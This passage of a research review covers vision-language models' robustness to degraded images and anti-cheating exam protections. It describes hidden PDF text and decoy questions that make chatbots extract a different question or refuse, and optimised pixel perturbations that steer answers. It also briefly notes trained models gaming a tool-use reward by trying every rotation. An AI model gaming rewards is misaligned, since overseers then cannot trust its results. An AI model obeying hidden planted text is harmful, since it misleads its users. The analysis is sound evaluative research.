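Most of RECAP's lead over GRPO on perturbed images was already present on clean images. The four types of perturbation lowered RECAP's score by an average of 7.2 points and GRPO's by 8.2, though compression lowered RECAP's score slightly more than GRPO's. According to the paper's text, RECAP's lead narrows when many patches are missing, but in the published scores its lead is largest in that condition.

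RECAP adds little for answers of 30 words or fewer, which are too short for the model's attention to leave the image and return. It can also direct attention back to the wrong part of the image. About 15% of its remaining errors on HallusionBench came from questions with a conspicuous but irrelevant object. A stray line across a circuit could cause the same problem, but Kang and colleagues did not test RECAP on damaged circuit diagrams or on warped or rotated images.

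### Redrawing the picture before answering

*Robust-U1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to repair a damaged picture and then answer questions using both the damaged and repaired versions. The starting point was BAGEL, an open model that can both read and generate images. The model first learned restoration from 750,000 pairs of damaged and clean photographs. Reinforcement learning then rewarded repairs that resembled the clean original in overall content and in the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches (measured by SSIM). Finally, the model learned to answer questions using both pictures.

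On R-Bench, a test with realistically damaged photographs, the average score rose from 0.577 to 0.740 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | BAGEL | Robust-U1 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.652 | 0.715 |
| Open questions | 0.626 | 0.706 |
| Captions | 0.454 | 0.799 |

Captions account for about 70% of the total gain, and another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, scores them. Some of that gain may reflect a better style of description rather than more accurate perception of the image. The 6-point gain on multiple-choice questions is a more reliable measure of how much the repair helps a model answer correctly.

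On three other benchmarks, BAGEL scored 3.4, 6.5 and 5.6 points lower on pictures with the heaviest artificial damage than on clean ones, and Robust-U1 scored 1.6, 3.3 and 5.4 points lower. The repair roughly halved the drop on the first two benchmarks and barely changed it on the third.

Robust-U1 takes 55 seconds per answer, compared with 1.8 seconds for a standard model. A faster version that repairs a picture only when it detects damage takes 24.6 seconds and scores 0.708. Four separate restoration programs did not work as well, giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores between 0.458 and 0.551. The standard model in the timing test scored 0.620 without repair, so if that model was also Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the programs made its answers worse.

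A generated repair can also invent details. Tang and colleagues give the example of an unreadable number plate that becomes sharp but shows the wrong number. In 4.1% of cases, the model answered correctly from the clean original but wrongly from the repaired picture.

This risk may be greater for diagrams. Suppose a digit in a Karnaugh map affects one patch in a thousand. If the model redraws a blurred 0 as a crisp 1, the average patch similarity falls by at most about 0.001, so the training hardly penalises the mistake. The answer may then be wrong, and the error can't be seen in the repaired map.

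None of the four benchmarks focuses on diagrams. One, MMStar, includes some geometry questions, but Tang and colleagues report only its overall score, so the effect of repair on geometry figures or circuits is unknown. The model had probably seen much of the test damage before, because its first training stage used ImageNet-C. The researchers acknowledge that rare kinds of damage remain largely unexplored.

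### Voting over several copies

A model can also answer the same question from several versions of a picture and compare the results. Zhou, Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Diagram Reasoning*, made ten damaged copies of each scientific diagram, using noise, specks, motion blur, covered areas and slight rotation. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered from the original and all ten copies. If too few of the eleven answers agreed, the system showed the answers to the model and asked it to reconsider. The reported robustness score rose from 65.4% to 74.5%, above GPT-4V's 72.1%.

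That comparison is misleading, and GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5 were also old models by August 2025. Under the paper's definition, an ordinary model must answer correctly on every version of a diagram, while the new method needs only one correct final answer. The method also has access to the clean original. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 78.9% on the clean diagrams alone, so using only those would have beaten the method's reported 74.5% and taken 1.5 seconds per question instead of 17.5.

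The scores don't fit the definition either. A model that is right on every version of a diagram is also right on every version with a covered area. The overall score therefore cannot exceed the score for covered areas, but the paper reports 65.4% overall and 58.9% for covered areas. The test used real diagrams and charts, but it provides little evidence of how well the method works.

When only a damaged picture is available, taking a majority vote across several attempts may still help if the errors vary. In Burger and colleagues' experiment, voting removed all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors on the damaged Karnaugh maps but could not help with the 14 damaged logic diagrams that the model got wrong in every run.

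### Cropping the relevant part

In visual chain-of-thought, a model edits the picture as part of its reasoning, usually by cropping the part that seems relevant. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, tested this with two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and VisCoT-7B. They used bird photographs, scanned receipts, documents and pictures containing text. Eight of the twelve perturbations came from ImageNet-C:

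- Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise (specks)
- defocus blur and zoom blur
- pixelation, elastic distortion and reduced contrast

The other four were optimised attacks on the models' encoders, known as FGSM, BIM, PGD and C&W.

With cropping, the average relative drop was 26.3%, compared with 18.6% without it. But the models with cropping were still more accurate in 79 of the 96 comparisons. Averages of the published accuracies show both effects:

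| Method | Clean | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Without cropping | 34% | 30% |
| With cropping | 50% | 38% |

Damage therefore halved the benefit of cropping, from 16 points to 8, but cropping is still the better choice for accuracy on these tasks. The relative drops are also unreliable when the score on clean images is very low. On receipts, for example, elastic distortion raised LLaVA-1.5's score without cropping from 9% to 17%, which counts in the average as a drop of −89%.

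Xu and colleagues trace the fragility to the choice of crop. The further the damage moved the crop from the relevant area, the more accuracy fell. A bad crop fills the model's second view with irrelevant detail, which would explain the drop. Their fix uses Grounding DINO, a program that finds objects in an image from a text description. It proposes several regions, and the model receives every region above a confidence threshold as an additional crop. Without further training, this raised accuracy by about 6% on average, and often by more than 10% on documents.

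The test uses perturbations that neither the original method nor the fix was trained on, but it includes no circuits or geometry figures. Cropping seems better suited to reading one small label than to tracing connections, since a wire can leave the cropped area before it reaches the next gate. Grounding DINO might also struggle to find "the second input of the OR gate" because it is not an object with a familiar appearance.

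### Rotating and enhancing pictures with code

Besides cropping a picture, a model that can run code can rotate it, raise the contrast or filter out specks, then look at the result and try again. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Programming Vision*, credit OpenAI's o3 with popularising this approach. They first measured how much models need it by rotating and flipping the pictures in OCRBench, a test of reading text, and ChartQAPro, a test of understanding charts. The scores are percentages.

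| Picture | OCRBench: GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | ChartQAPro: GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 83.1 | 87.1 | 50.3 | 66.8 |
| Rotated 90° | 61.9 | 68.2 | 40.9 | 63.8 |
| Rotated 180° | 46.6 | 67.9 | 33.8 | 59.7 |
| Rotated 270° | 63.7 | 71.5 | 41.3 | 61.6 |
| Flipped horizontally | 48.1 | 39.4 | 33.1 | 45.6 |
| Flipped vertically | 12.9 | 41.3 | 25.3 | 58.2 |

Gemini lost 16 to 19 points on rotated text but only 3 to 7 on rotated charts. One line of code can undo a rotation exactly, so in principle a model could recover almost all of these losses. But the model must first recognize the rotation, which is difficult. Guo and colleagues applied one of five rotations or flips to a picture and asked models which one it was. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly, while people made no mistakes.

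The researchers then trained Qwen models to write such code. The models first learned from about 5,000 worked examples by GPT-5, which had been given information about the required correction. They then practised on about 40,000 problems, with rewards for right answers and for using the right tool. This led models to try every rotation in turn to collect the reward for the correct one, or to rotate pictures that were already upright, so the researchers added penalties for unnecessary steps.

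Guo and colleagues report significant gains on rotated and flipped pictures, but the training had included the same rotations and flips. They also observed that the models began to use tools that had not appeared in the reinforcement-learning data, which is more relevant to unfamiliar image damage. The tests included charts but no circuit diagrams or Karnaugh maps.

*TIR-Bench* (2025) tests a similar skill with a prompt that asks the model to rotate a picture by each angle in the answer options and check which is correct. *ThinkMorph-SSL* (2026) trains a model to undo a rotation or flip and to describe the picture before and after the correction. One published example seems to have its labels reversed, since it describes the screens in the "degraded" picture as readable and those in the "restored" picture as mirror writing.

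Code could also reverse part of the damage in Burger and colleagues' experiment. Their affine warp moves each point (x, y) to x′ = ax + by + e and y′ = cx + dy + f. If a model can locate three corners of the original page, each corner gives two equations, which is enough to find all six numbers. The original position of every point is then

x = [d(x′ − e) − b(y′ − f)] / (ad − bc)

y = [a(y′ − f) − c(x′ − e)] / (ad − bc).

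Reversing the warp restores the shapes completely, apart from slight blurring, so a warp alone would give an exam little protection from a model that can find the corners. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, also easily reduces isolated specks, but it can erase very thin wires.

Stray lines are harder to remove. If a line has the same thickness and darkness as the wires, no simple filter can separate them, and the model has to work out which lines make sense as part of a circuit. It would be useful to test a model on the damaged logic diagrams with and without code, applying warping, specks and stray lines separately. Code should recover most of the accuracy lost to warping and much less of that lost to stray lines.

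## Degrading or marking exam questions to stop AI answers

Exam protection aims to produce a question that a student can read and solve but a VLM answers wrongly. Burger and colleagues require that producing the question take minutes of computing rather than hours, and that the result stay legible without changing the problem. A teacher also needs the protection to work on models they have never tested, because students choose their own chatbots. Students can also ask again, so the chance of getting at least one right answer in several tries must be low.

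### Several tries at one question

Suppose a model solves a damaged question half the time and a student tries three times. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one right answer is

1 − (1 − 0.5)³ = 87.5%.

To keep this chance below 10%, the model would have to succeed on no more than about 3.5% of single tries.

Real tries are correlated because the model receives the same damaged picture each time. In the extreme case, it always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. Its success rate per try is still 50%, but asking again doesn't help the student. Burger and colleagues' results lean towards this extreme, since a Gemini model that failed on a damaged logic diagram usually failed in all three runs.

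This correlation helps the teacher only if the student uses just one model. The two Gemini models may have failed on different diagrams, so a student who asked both might have had anywhere from 0 to 14 diagrams left unsolved.

The student also has to know which answer is right. A majority vote over three independent tries at 50% each is still right only half the time. The 87.5% chance of getting at least one correct answer helps only a student who can recognise it, for instance because an online homework system accepts several submissions. Anyone who understands Karnaugh map notation can also easily check a formula against the 16 cells, though a student who does this has at least practised part of the exercise.

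### Changing the picture or the file

Visible degradation changes the pixels, so it survives a screenshot or a phone photograph. It relies only on the model having to read the damaged picture. Software can undo some of the damage, but Burger and colleagues' warp is harder to reverse than a simple tilt because it is piecewise affine. It shifts the points of a grid by different random amounts, so each piece of the picture has its own affine transformation with six parameters. The positions of three page corners would be enough to reverse a single affine warp, but not this one.

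Document-layer protection changes what software extracts from a file without changing the visible page. A PDF contains both text codes and instructions for drawing the page, and the two don't have to match, so a student can see one question while a chatbot extracts another. This protection depends on the model receiving the teacher's own file and relying on the text inside it.

Salim, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier version of this idea on introductory programming assignments in *Impeding LLM-assisted Cheating in Introductory Programming Assignments via Adversarial Perturbation*. They altered the assignments, for example by replacing some words with pictures of those words. The page still looked complete, but copying its text into ChatGPT left out the pictures. Thirty undergraduates then tried to solve altered assignments with ChatGPT, nearly all of them using GPT-3.5. The alterations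 lowered the average score by 77%, but this figure uses the most effective alteration for each assignment, chosen after the results were known. No single technique lowered scores by more than about 31%. Salim and colleagues warned that the effect might be temporary.

*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (Alexander, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) continued this work with homoglyphs, characters that look alike but have different codes. Homoglyphs alone did not stop popular chatbots from solving a textbook question, even after the researchers had replaced nearly every character and made it hard for people to read. The models may have memorised such questions, so the researchers changed a detail, such as the size of a jug, and disguised the new number with a homoglyph. The models then tended to answer the original version.

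Alexander and colleagues fooled both ChatGPT and Gemini on all 69 questions, needing fewer than two attempts per question on average for each model. However, they do not report how often a model would fail again on the same question. They also left out the other 95 questions in their collection because these contained diagrams or other visual elements.

### Integrity Shield and DoPE

In January 2026, a team at Arizona State University presented two document-layer systems for whole exams. *INTEGRITY SHIELD* (Shekhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system blocked 91% to 94% of exams on the commercial models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An exam counts as blocked if the model refuses or gives no usable answers.

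The size of the test is unclear. The abstract gives 30 exams, but the main text describes a ten-exam benchmark. With 30 exams and one run each, a model could score 90.0% or 93.3% but nothing in between. The published scores for the stronger version are 91.7%, 92.3%, 92.9% and 93.6%, so they must come from repeated runs or some other count.

The system is also designed to leave a signature by steering each answer towards a particular wrong option. Shekhar and colleagues recovered this signature from 89–93% of answers. If the models gave usable answers on fewer than a tenth of the exams, this rate may be based on very few exams. In the paper's one worked example, the lighter version of the protection led all four models to option B, which the paper calls wrong but also lists as the correct answer.

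Shekhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *DOPE*, ran a much larger test of the second system, using 1,826 exams built from public question sets and open course materials, with two GPT and two Claude models. In 96.3% of attempts, the protection prevented a usable answer or misled the model. This average uses the best version of the protection for each model, which a teacher could not choose in advance, but using one version for all four would still have given about 94% or 96%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have identical prevention rates in all 15 combinations of method and question format, so one set of results may be a copy of the other.

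The two papers also report different results for a simpler method that only adds invisible text. It stopped 63% of attempts in DoPE's test but only 4% to 7% in Integrity Shield's. Since the same team ran both tests, the success of document-layer protection seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

DoPE also checks students' answers for signs of the decoy questions. It detects 91.4% of AI-assisted submissions and wrongly flags 8.7% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 students copied from a chatbot, the system would flag about 91 of them and 78 of the 900 honest students, so nearly half of the flags would be false. Shekhar and colleagues cite Vanderbilt University, which switched off an AI detector because even 1% false positives on 75,000 papers would mean about 750 wrongful accusations a year. At 8.7%, there would be about 6,500. The researchers reject automatic penalties and want a person to review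 every flag.

Both systems depend on the file reaching the model intact. Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that the effect largely disappears with screenshots, which contain only the visible page. Retyping the questions removes it completely, and took about 18 minutes for 20 questions in a small timing study. Software can also look for the hidden text, and *PhantomLint* (2025) presents a tool for finding hidden prompts in documents however they are hidden. If AI companies added such a check to their upload pipelines, document-layer protection could stop working even if the models didn't improve.

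Both papers break down their results by multiple-choice, true/false and long-form questions, but not by whether a question needs a diagram. Document-layer protection may have less text to act on when the written question is only "Give the simplest formula for this map" and the figure contains everything else.

*AIRRI* (2026) tries to combine the two designs in an on-screen reading interface. It displays text in a form that people can read but that hinders image-to-text software, even on screenshots. Students would then have to transcribe the assignment by hand before giving it to a chatbot.

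### Optimised perturbations on exam questions

Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, tested whether optimised perturbations work better than fixed recipes. They took 300 multiple-choice questions with images from MMMU, MMBench and ScienceQA and chose one wrong answer for each. They then used six open models to search for small pixel changes that made this answer more likely. No pixel could change by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

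The researchers gave the altered images to six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. For each model, they counted only the questions it had answered correctly on the clean image. The table gives the average results as percentages.

| Question set | Still correct | Chosen wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 90.4 | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| MMBench | 91.3 | 8.2 | 0.5 |
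| ScienceQA | 96.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

This fails to block answers, and ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the small losses. On MMMU, 37% of the errors matched the targeted wrong answer, close to the one third expected by chance on a question with four options. On MMBench the share was 94%, so the perturbation clearly steered some answers.

Optimised images can have stronger effects in other tasks. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples of GPT, Gemini and Claude models all describing a panda as a dog. The examples were selected, so they don't show how often such images work, and misnaming an object is a different kind of error from choosing a particular wrong exam answer.

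Braun and colleagues use the few successes to detect copying. They built an assignment from 20 questions on which a model repeatedly gave the chosen wrong answer over 30 queries. The correlation between tries helps here, because a student who copies every answer will probably repeat the same unusual mistakes. They calculate that the test flags at least 95% of such students and fewer than 8 in 10,000 honest ones.

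No students took the assignment, so the low false-positive rate depends on five researchers' estimates of how often honest students would choose those wrong answers. Under a more cautious assumption, the test would wrongly flag about 2% of honest students. The test is also less reliable for models that the teacher did not plan for. It worked well for Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers had not used to build the assignment, but catching 95% of students copying from GPT-5.4 would mean wrongly flagging about 26% of honest students.

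Steering worked best when a question could not be answered without the image, which is true of most questions about circuit diagrams and Karnaugh maps. But the method needs a short list of answer options, whereas Burger and colleagues' questions ask for a formula. Braun and colleagues also did not test printed and rephotographed questions, and a camera could easily blur the fine pixel changes. The evidence therefore does not yet cover optimised perturbations of logic diagrams and Karnaugh maps.

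### Costs for students and teachers

Every student has to read a degraded question, including those who would never have cheated. Burger and colleagues warn that the degradation may create problems for students who have impaired vision or use assistive technology. Magnifying a noisy diagram also magnifies the noise. A blind student needs a written description of the circuit, but a chatbot could use that description to solve the problem without the picture. The teacher could give clean copies only to students who need them, but if one of those copies were shared, the whole class could give it to a chatbot.

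Document-layer protection could also harm blind students. A screen reader, which reads a page aloud, typically works from the text in the file, as a chatbot does. A blind student might therefore hear the decoy question, answer it correctly and receive both a zero and a flag for cheating. Shekhar and colleagues say they designed DoPE not to interfere with screen readers, and they advise teachers to involve disability services. But in their human evaluation, 12 graduate students compared pages by eye. *Integrity Shield*, by the same group, lists screen readers among the real-world conditions its tests did not cover.

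The computing costs little, but the checking may take a lot of a teacher's time. Someone has to check that every degraded picture is still readable and that current models fail on it. Testing 30 questions three times on each of four chatbots takes 360 runs, and a new model may require another round. The final calibration of Braun and colleagues' assignment cost about $7 for three models, excluding the search for suitable questions. Their full pool of 300 questions yielded only two non-overlapping assignments.

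The most important missing evidence is a legibility study in which students solve the damaged questions. Burger and colleagues judged legibility themselves. In Braun and colleagues' study, three annotators compared each clean image with its altered version and judged in 93% of cases that both had the same answerable content. But the annotators saw the images side by side, while a student in an exam sees only the altered one.

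Such a study would be feasible. If students solve 80% of the clean diagrams, detecting a fall to 75% at the usual significance level and power takes about 1,100 answers to each version, assuming the answers are independent. A course with 110 students could supply these if each student solved ten clean and ten damaged diagrams. The study should also record how long the students take, because a readable but tiring diagram can still lower marks in a timed exam.

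### Stopgap or futile arms race

Burger and colleagues call degrading exam questions a workable near-term stopgap, but they think relying on it is probably "a futile arms race".

The argument for degrading exam questions as a stopgap is that it makes the laziest form of cheating less reliable. Burger and colleagues are mainly concerned with what they call trivial plagiarism, in which a student photographs a question and copies the answer without thinking about either. If the answers are sometimes wrong, the student has a reason to check them, which requires some understanding. Teachers can also degrade questions without monitoring students or accusing anyone of cheating.

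The behavioural evidence is mixed on whether students do the work themselves when AI tools fail. Alexander and colleagues cite the 2024 programming study by Salim and colleagues as a sign that they do, but students in that study who noticed an alteration relied on ChatGPT to get past it in 32 of 49 cases. Salim and colleagues had also told the students to use ChatGPT, so the study is weak evidence of what students would do with real homework.

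A partial loss of accuracy may also be too small to deter students. Both Gemini models still solved at least 70% of the damaged logic diagrams, which would be a passing mark in many courses and may be enough for a student who has no time to do the homework.

Degrading a question can work only if some level of damage leaves it readable to students but not to models. In preliminary tests, Burger and colleagues found that models could solve some circuit problems that people could no longer read. Damaging those images further would only have hurt the students. If this is generally true of blur, noise and photocopying, no amount of them can protect an exam.

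That observation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the paper doesn't report how many images or models it covers. A model might also guess a standard resistor circuit from a few visible numbers. Whether people or models fail first may also depend on the recipe. For example, a stray line that a student recognises as a scratch may mislead a model that can read a heavily blurred diagram. To settle the question, researchers would have to test people and models on the same pictures at increasing levels of damage, separately for each recipe.

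In the long term, Burger and colleagues propose redesigning assessments, in particular to exploit the models' spatial and geometric blind spots. Like blurred questions, questions that depend on these blind spots protect an exam only until a model learns to answer them. Oral checks avoid this problem because they test whether students can explain their own answers. Shekhar and colleagues recommend a brief oral check when their system flags a student.

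Burger and colleagues call for a comparison of degraded questions with redesigned assessments but did not run one. A course could give one group degraded homework and another group clean homework followed by a short oral question, then compare both groups' results in a supervised exam. This would measure how much the students learned, which matters more to a teacher than how much the degradation lowers a chatbot's score.

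## Whether stronger and newer models resist better

If a teacher degrades a circuit diagram so that chatbots misread it, how long the protection lasts depends on how much better newer models read damaged pictures. The only direct evidence comes from tests that give several models the same pictures. Most of these tests compare larger and smaller models of about the same age, and few compare a model with its successor.

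### Measuring the loss

Burger and colleagues write that less complex models were "proportionally" more vulnerable than larger ones. That word matters, because the ranking depends on how one measures the loss. These are the majority-vote results on the 80 logic diagrams:

| Model | Correct, clean | Correct, perturbed | Drop, in points | Relative drop | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78 | 61 | 21.2 | 22% | 12 |
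| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77 | 56 | 26.2 | 27% | 11 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12 | 5 | 8.8 | 58% | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 3 | 5.0 | 57% | 2.5 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku lost less than half as many points as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but those points were 58% of its original accuracy, compared with 22% for Gemini. Claude's small drop in points is a floor effect, because it solved only 12 clean diagrams and so could not have lost more than 15 points. GPT-4o-mini scored zero on clean Karnaugh maps, so its relative drop there is undefined.

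The relative drop corrects for the floor, but it is the right measure only if the damage takes the same share of every model's accuracy. If the damage made a random fifth of the diagrams unreadable, for example, every model would lose about a fifth of its accuracy. If it made every diagram harder by a similar amount, comparing odds would be more suitable, and by that measure the Gemini models lost the most. However, odds are unstable when accuracy is near 100%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's odds fell by a factor of 12, but one more error on the clean diagrams would have reduced that factor to 8.

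For a teacher, the accuracy that remains matters more than any of these measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro still solved 76% of the perturbed diagrams and Claude 4.5 Haiku 6%. Students can choose their model, so the protection depends on how well the best model they can use does on the perturbed diagrams. The drop in accuracy shows whether perturbing the diagrams was worth the effort. It added little protection against Claude 4.5 Haiku, which already failed 85% of the clean diagrams, and students can get around that model's weakness by switching to a better one.

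### Larger models of the same generation

In VLM-RobustBench, the largest model of each family lost the smallest share of its visual gain on MMBench. The table gives the mean relative corruption error in per cent, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Family | Sizes | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 4B, 8B, 30B | 3.9, 5.2, 3.5 | −6.8, 4.7, 12.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 4B, 8B, 14B | 7.7, 6.5, 6.0 | 11.6, 16.5, 5.2 |
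| Molmo2 | 4B, 8B | 5.5, 4.4 | 4.9, 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 6.4 | 24.2 |

Larger models have only a tiny advantage in the Qwen family. The difference between 3.9% and 3.5% is about 0.2 points of accuracy, or two of the 869 questions. On MMMU-Pro the order is reversed, and the largest Qwen model lost the most.

A model's family matters more than its number of parameters. Qwen3-VL-4B lost a smaller share of its MMBench score than models three times its size from other families. Strong shot noise lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' by 5.1. Strong pixelation lowered the InternVL models' score by 13.0 points and the Qwen models' by 6.1. A perturbation that greatly lowers the score of one company's model may therefore have little effect on another's.

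Saxena and colleagues also compare the models' errors on damaged pictures directly. Qwen3-VL-30B did best of the nine models on MMBench, averaging 63% as many errors as Gemma. The ratio was the same on clean pictures, where the two models' error rates were 9.3% and 14.7%, so Qwen's whole advantage over Gemma was there before any damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same for newer networks on ImageNet-C.

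Wani and colleagues conclude that robustness does not improve with scale. They counted the SEED-Bench images for which at least one perturbation changed the model's answer.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Images with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 39.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 25.5% |
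| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 67.1% |

(A 32B Qwen model changed its answers even more often, but its clean accuracy was only 44%, probably because of the scoring method.)

This is good evidence that larger models' answers are no more stable, but weaker evidence about accuracy, because a changed answer can correct an error as well as introduce one. The smallest LLaVA model has the most stable answers, but its accuracy is not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so its answers may be stable because it makes little use of the picture. Some perturbations also add a misleading written instruction instead of degrading the image, and a model that reads better may be more likely to follow it.

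Rehman and Shafique likewise conclude that clean accuracy does not reliably predict robustness, but the anomalies in their results make this weak support.

### Recent models under noise and rotation

Sun and colleagues' distraction benchmark is one of the few tests that compare models with their successors on the same pictures. The performance drop from distractions roughly halved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and shrank even more from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to Qwen3-VL-8B. This is the clearest sign of improvement between generations, but the benchmark doesn't cover blur or warping.

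*Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, September 2026) also provides evidence on noise. It tested ten hosted models on 680 computer-generated pictures, including geometry figures, coordinate grids and route puzzles, with five questions about each picture. The researchers added grey grain at three strengths. The strongest had a standard deviation of 0.16 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is more than the "strong" noise in VLM-RobustBench.

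Always giving the most common answer to each question type would score about 34%. The last column shows how much of its lead over that baseline each model lost.

| Model | Clean | Strongest grain | Drop | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.1 | 64.0 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.4 | 56.2 | 6.1 | 22% |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.7 | 50.4 | 2.4 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8 | 49.8 | 1.1 | 7% |
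| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.7 | 47.1 | 2.6 | 17% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 44.4 | 42.4 | 1.9 | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.2 | 39.1 | 4.1 | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.4 | 40.3 | 2.1 | 26% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 41.8 | 39.4 | 2.4 | 32% |
| Inkling | 38.7 | 34.4 | 4.3 | 96% |

Jawaid and colleagues conclude that resistance to noise does not track clean accuracy. This holds for the drop in percentage points, where the two best models have the smallest and the largest drops. But the weaker models look more fragile when the drop is measured as a share of each model's lead over the baseline. The five weaker models lost 44% of their lead on average, and the five stronger ones lost 12%. The shares for the weakest models are rough, because their leads are small and the baseline comes from a larger set of pictures.

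The models also did little or no reasoning before they answered, so a student who uses a chatbot's reasoning mode may get better results. Grain is the only damage in this test, so it doesn't measure the effect of warping.

Connections are still a weak point even in clean images, which matters for wire tracing. On the same study's clean images, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 58% and Claude Opus 5 scored 48% on questions about connections and routes, while both scored 79% on questions about coordinates and bearings. The researchers do not report the effect of grain separately for the two kinds of question.

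Rotation harms recent models more than noise does. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) had eight models describe charts from scientific papers and scored the descriptions from 0 to 100 against experts' versions.

| Model | Original | Noise | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 90.2 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.8 | 82.1 | 65.3 |
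| Gemma-3-27B | 69.1 | 62.2 | 49.8 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 62.2 | 61.3 | 43.7 |

There is no sign here that stronger models resist rotation better. The two strongest lost 21 and 18 points, about as many as the two weakest, and GPT-5.2 described rotated charts about as well as Gemma described upright ones. These drops are approximate because the original scores come from 250 charts and the rotated scores from 100 of them. A poor description also does not always lead to a wrong answer.

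The same study shows that two equally capable models can fail in different ways. When the researchers blurred a label beyond recovery and asked about it, Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted uncertainty in 71% of cases. GPT-5.2 did so in 8% and made up an answer in 96%, with some replies doing both. Without a warning, a student may hand in the invented answer instead of retaking the photograph or typing in the missing label.

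### A corruption test with GLM-5.3

In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected GLM-5.3, a language model that cannot process images by itself, to the image encoder of Kimi K2.6. They trained only the connector, which has about 50 million parameters. They then tested the system on all 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions with clean images, without images and with nine moderate changes to the images.

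| Picture | Accuracy | Change from clean, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62.9 | – |
| No image | 41.9 | −21.0 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.02 | 64.6 | +1.7 |
| Noise, 0.05 | 64.7 | +1.9 |
| Noise, 0.10 | 63.2 | +0.4 |
| Brightness × 1.1 | 62.6 | −0.3 |
| Brightness × 1.25 | 62.7 | −0.2 |
| Brightness × 1.5 | 62.2 | −0.7 |
| Colour saturation 75% | 64.3 | +1.5 |
| Colour saturation 50% | 63.9 | +1.0 |
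| No colour | 63.8 | +0.9 |

None of the nine changes had a clear effect. The model answered at temperature 1, so repeated runs on the same images could also differ by a point or two.

To find levels that do cause harm, the researchers tried stronger noise and brightening on 180 of the questions. Noise of 0.25 lowered the score by 5.6 points, noise of 0.5 by 9.4 and noise of 1.0 by 19.4. Tripling the brightness had no clear effect, but multiplying it by 6 cost 11.7 points and by 12 cost 16.7. They then repeated the two most harmful settings on the other 1,550 questions. This is good practice, because the worst results in a small trial often owe something to bad luck. Here they held up:

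| Picture | Accuracy | Drop | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62.7 | – | – |
| Noise, 1.0 | 41.3 | 21.4 | 18.4–24.5 |
| Brightness × 12 | 45.2 | 17.5 | 14.6–20.3 |

GLM-5.3 still scored 41% with the strongest noise, but this was no better than its score with no image at all, so its language prior alone can explain the result.

The no-image score is also higher than the 36% that the nine models in VLM-RobustBench averaged on MMMU-Pro with clean images. The comparison is rough, since those models answered without reasoning first and were tested on a smaller sample. But it shows how a newer model can appear robust to perturbed images without being any better at reading them.

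Lee and colleagues did not test spatial changes, or whether people could still read the worst pictures. Their brightening would also affect a circuit diagram differently from a photograph. It multiplies each colour value by 12, so every value above 21 (out of 255) becomes the maximum. This wipes out most of a photograph but leaves black wires visible on white paper.

### Three routes to a higher score

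A newer model can do better on damaged pictures because it is better at the task in general, because damage affects it less, or because it guesses more from the text. The three can be separated with one equation:

accuracy on damaged pictures = no-image accuracy + visual gain − drop.

VLM-RobustBench has all the numbers needed for this. The table compares the smallest and largest Qwen3-VL models, averaging over all 133 settings.

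| | MMBench: 4B | 30B | MMMU-Pro: 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-image accuracy | 40.2 | 43.0 | 24.4 | 23.7 |
| Visual gain | 48.2 | 47.7 | 7.1 | 17.0 |
| Drop | 1.9 | 1.7 | −0.5 | 2.1 |
| Accuracy on damaged pictures | 86.5 | 89.0 | 32.0 | 38.6 |

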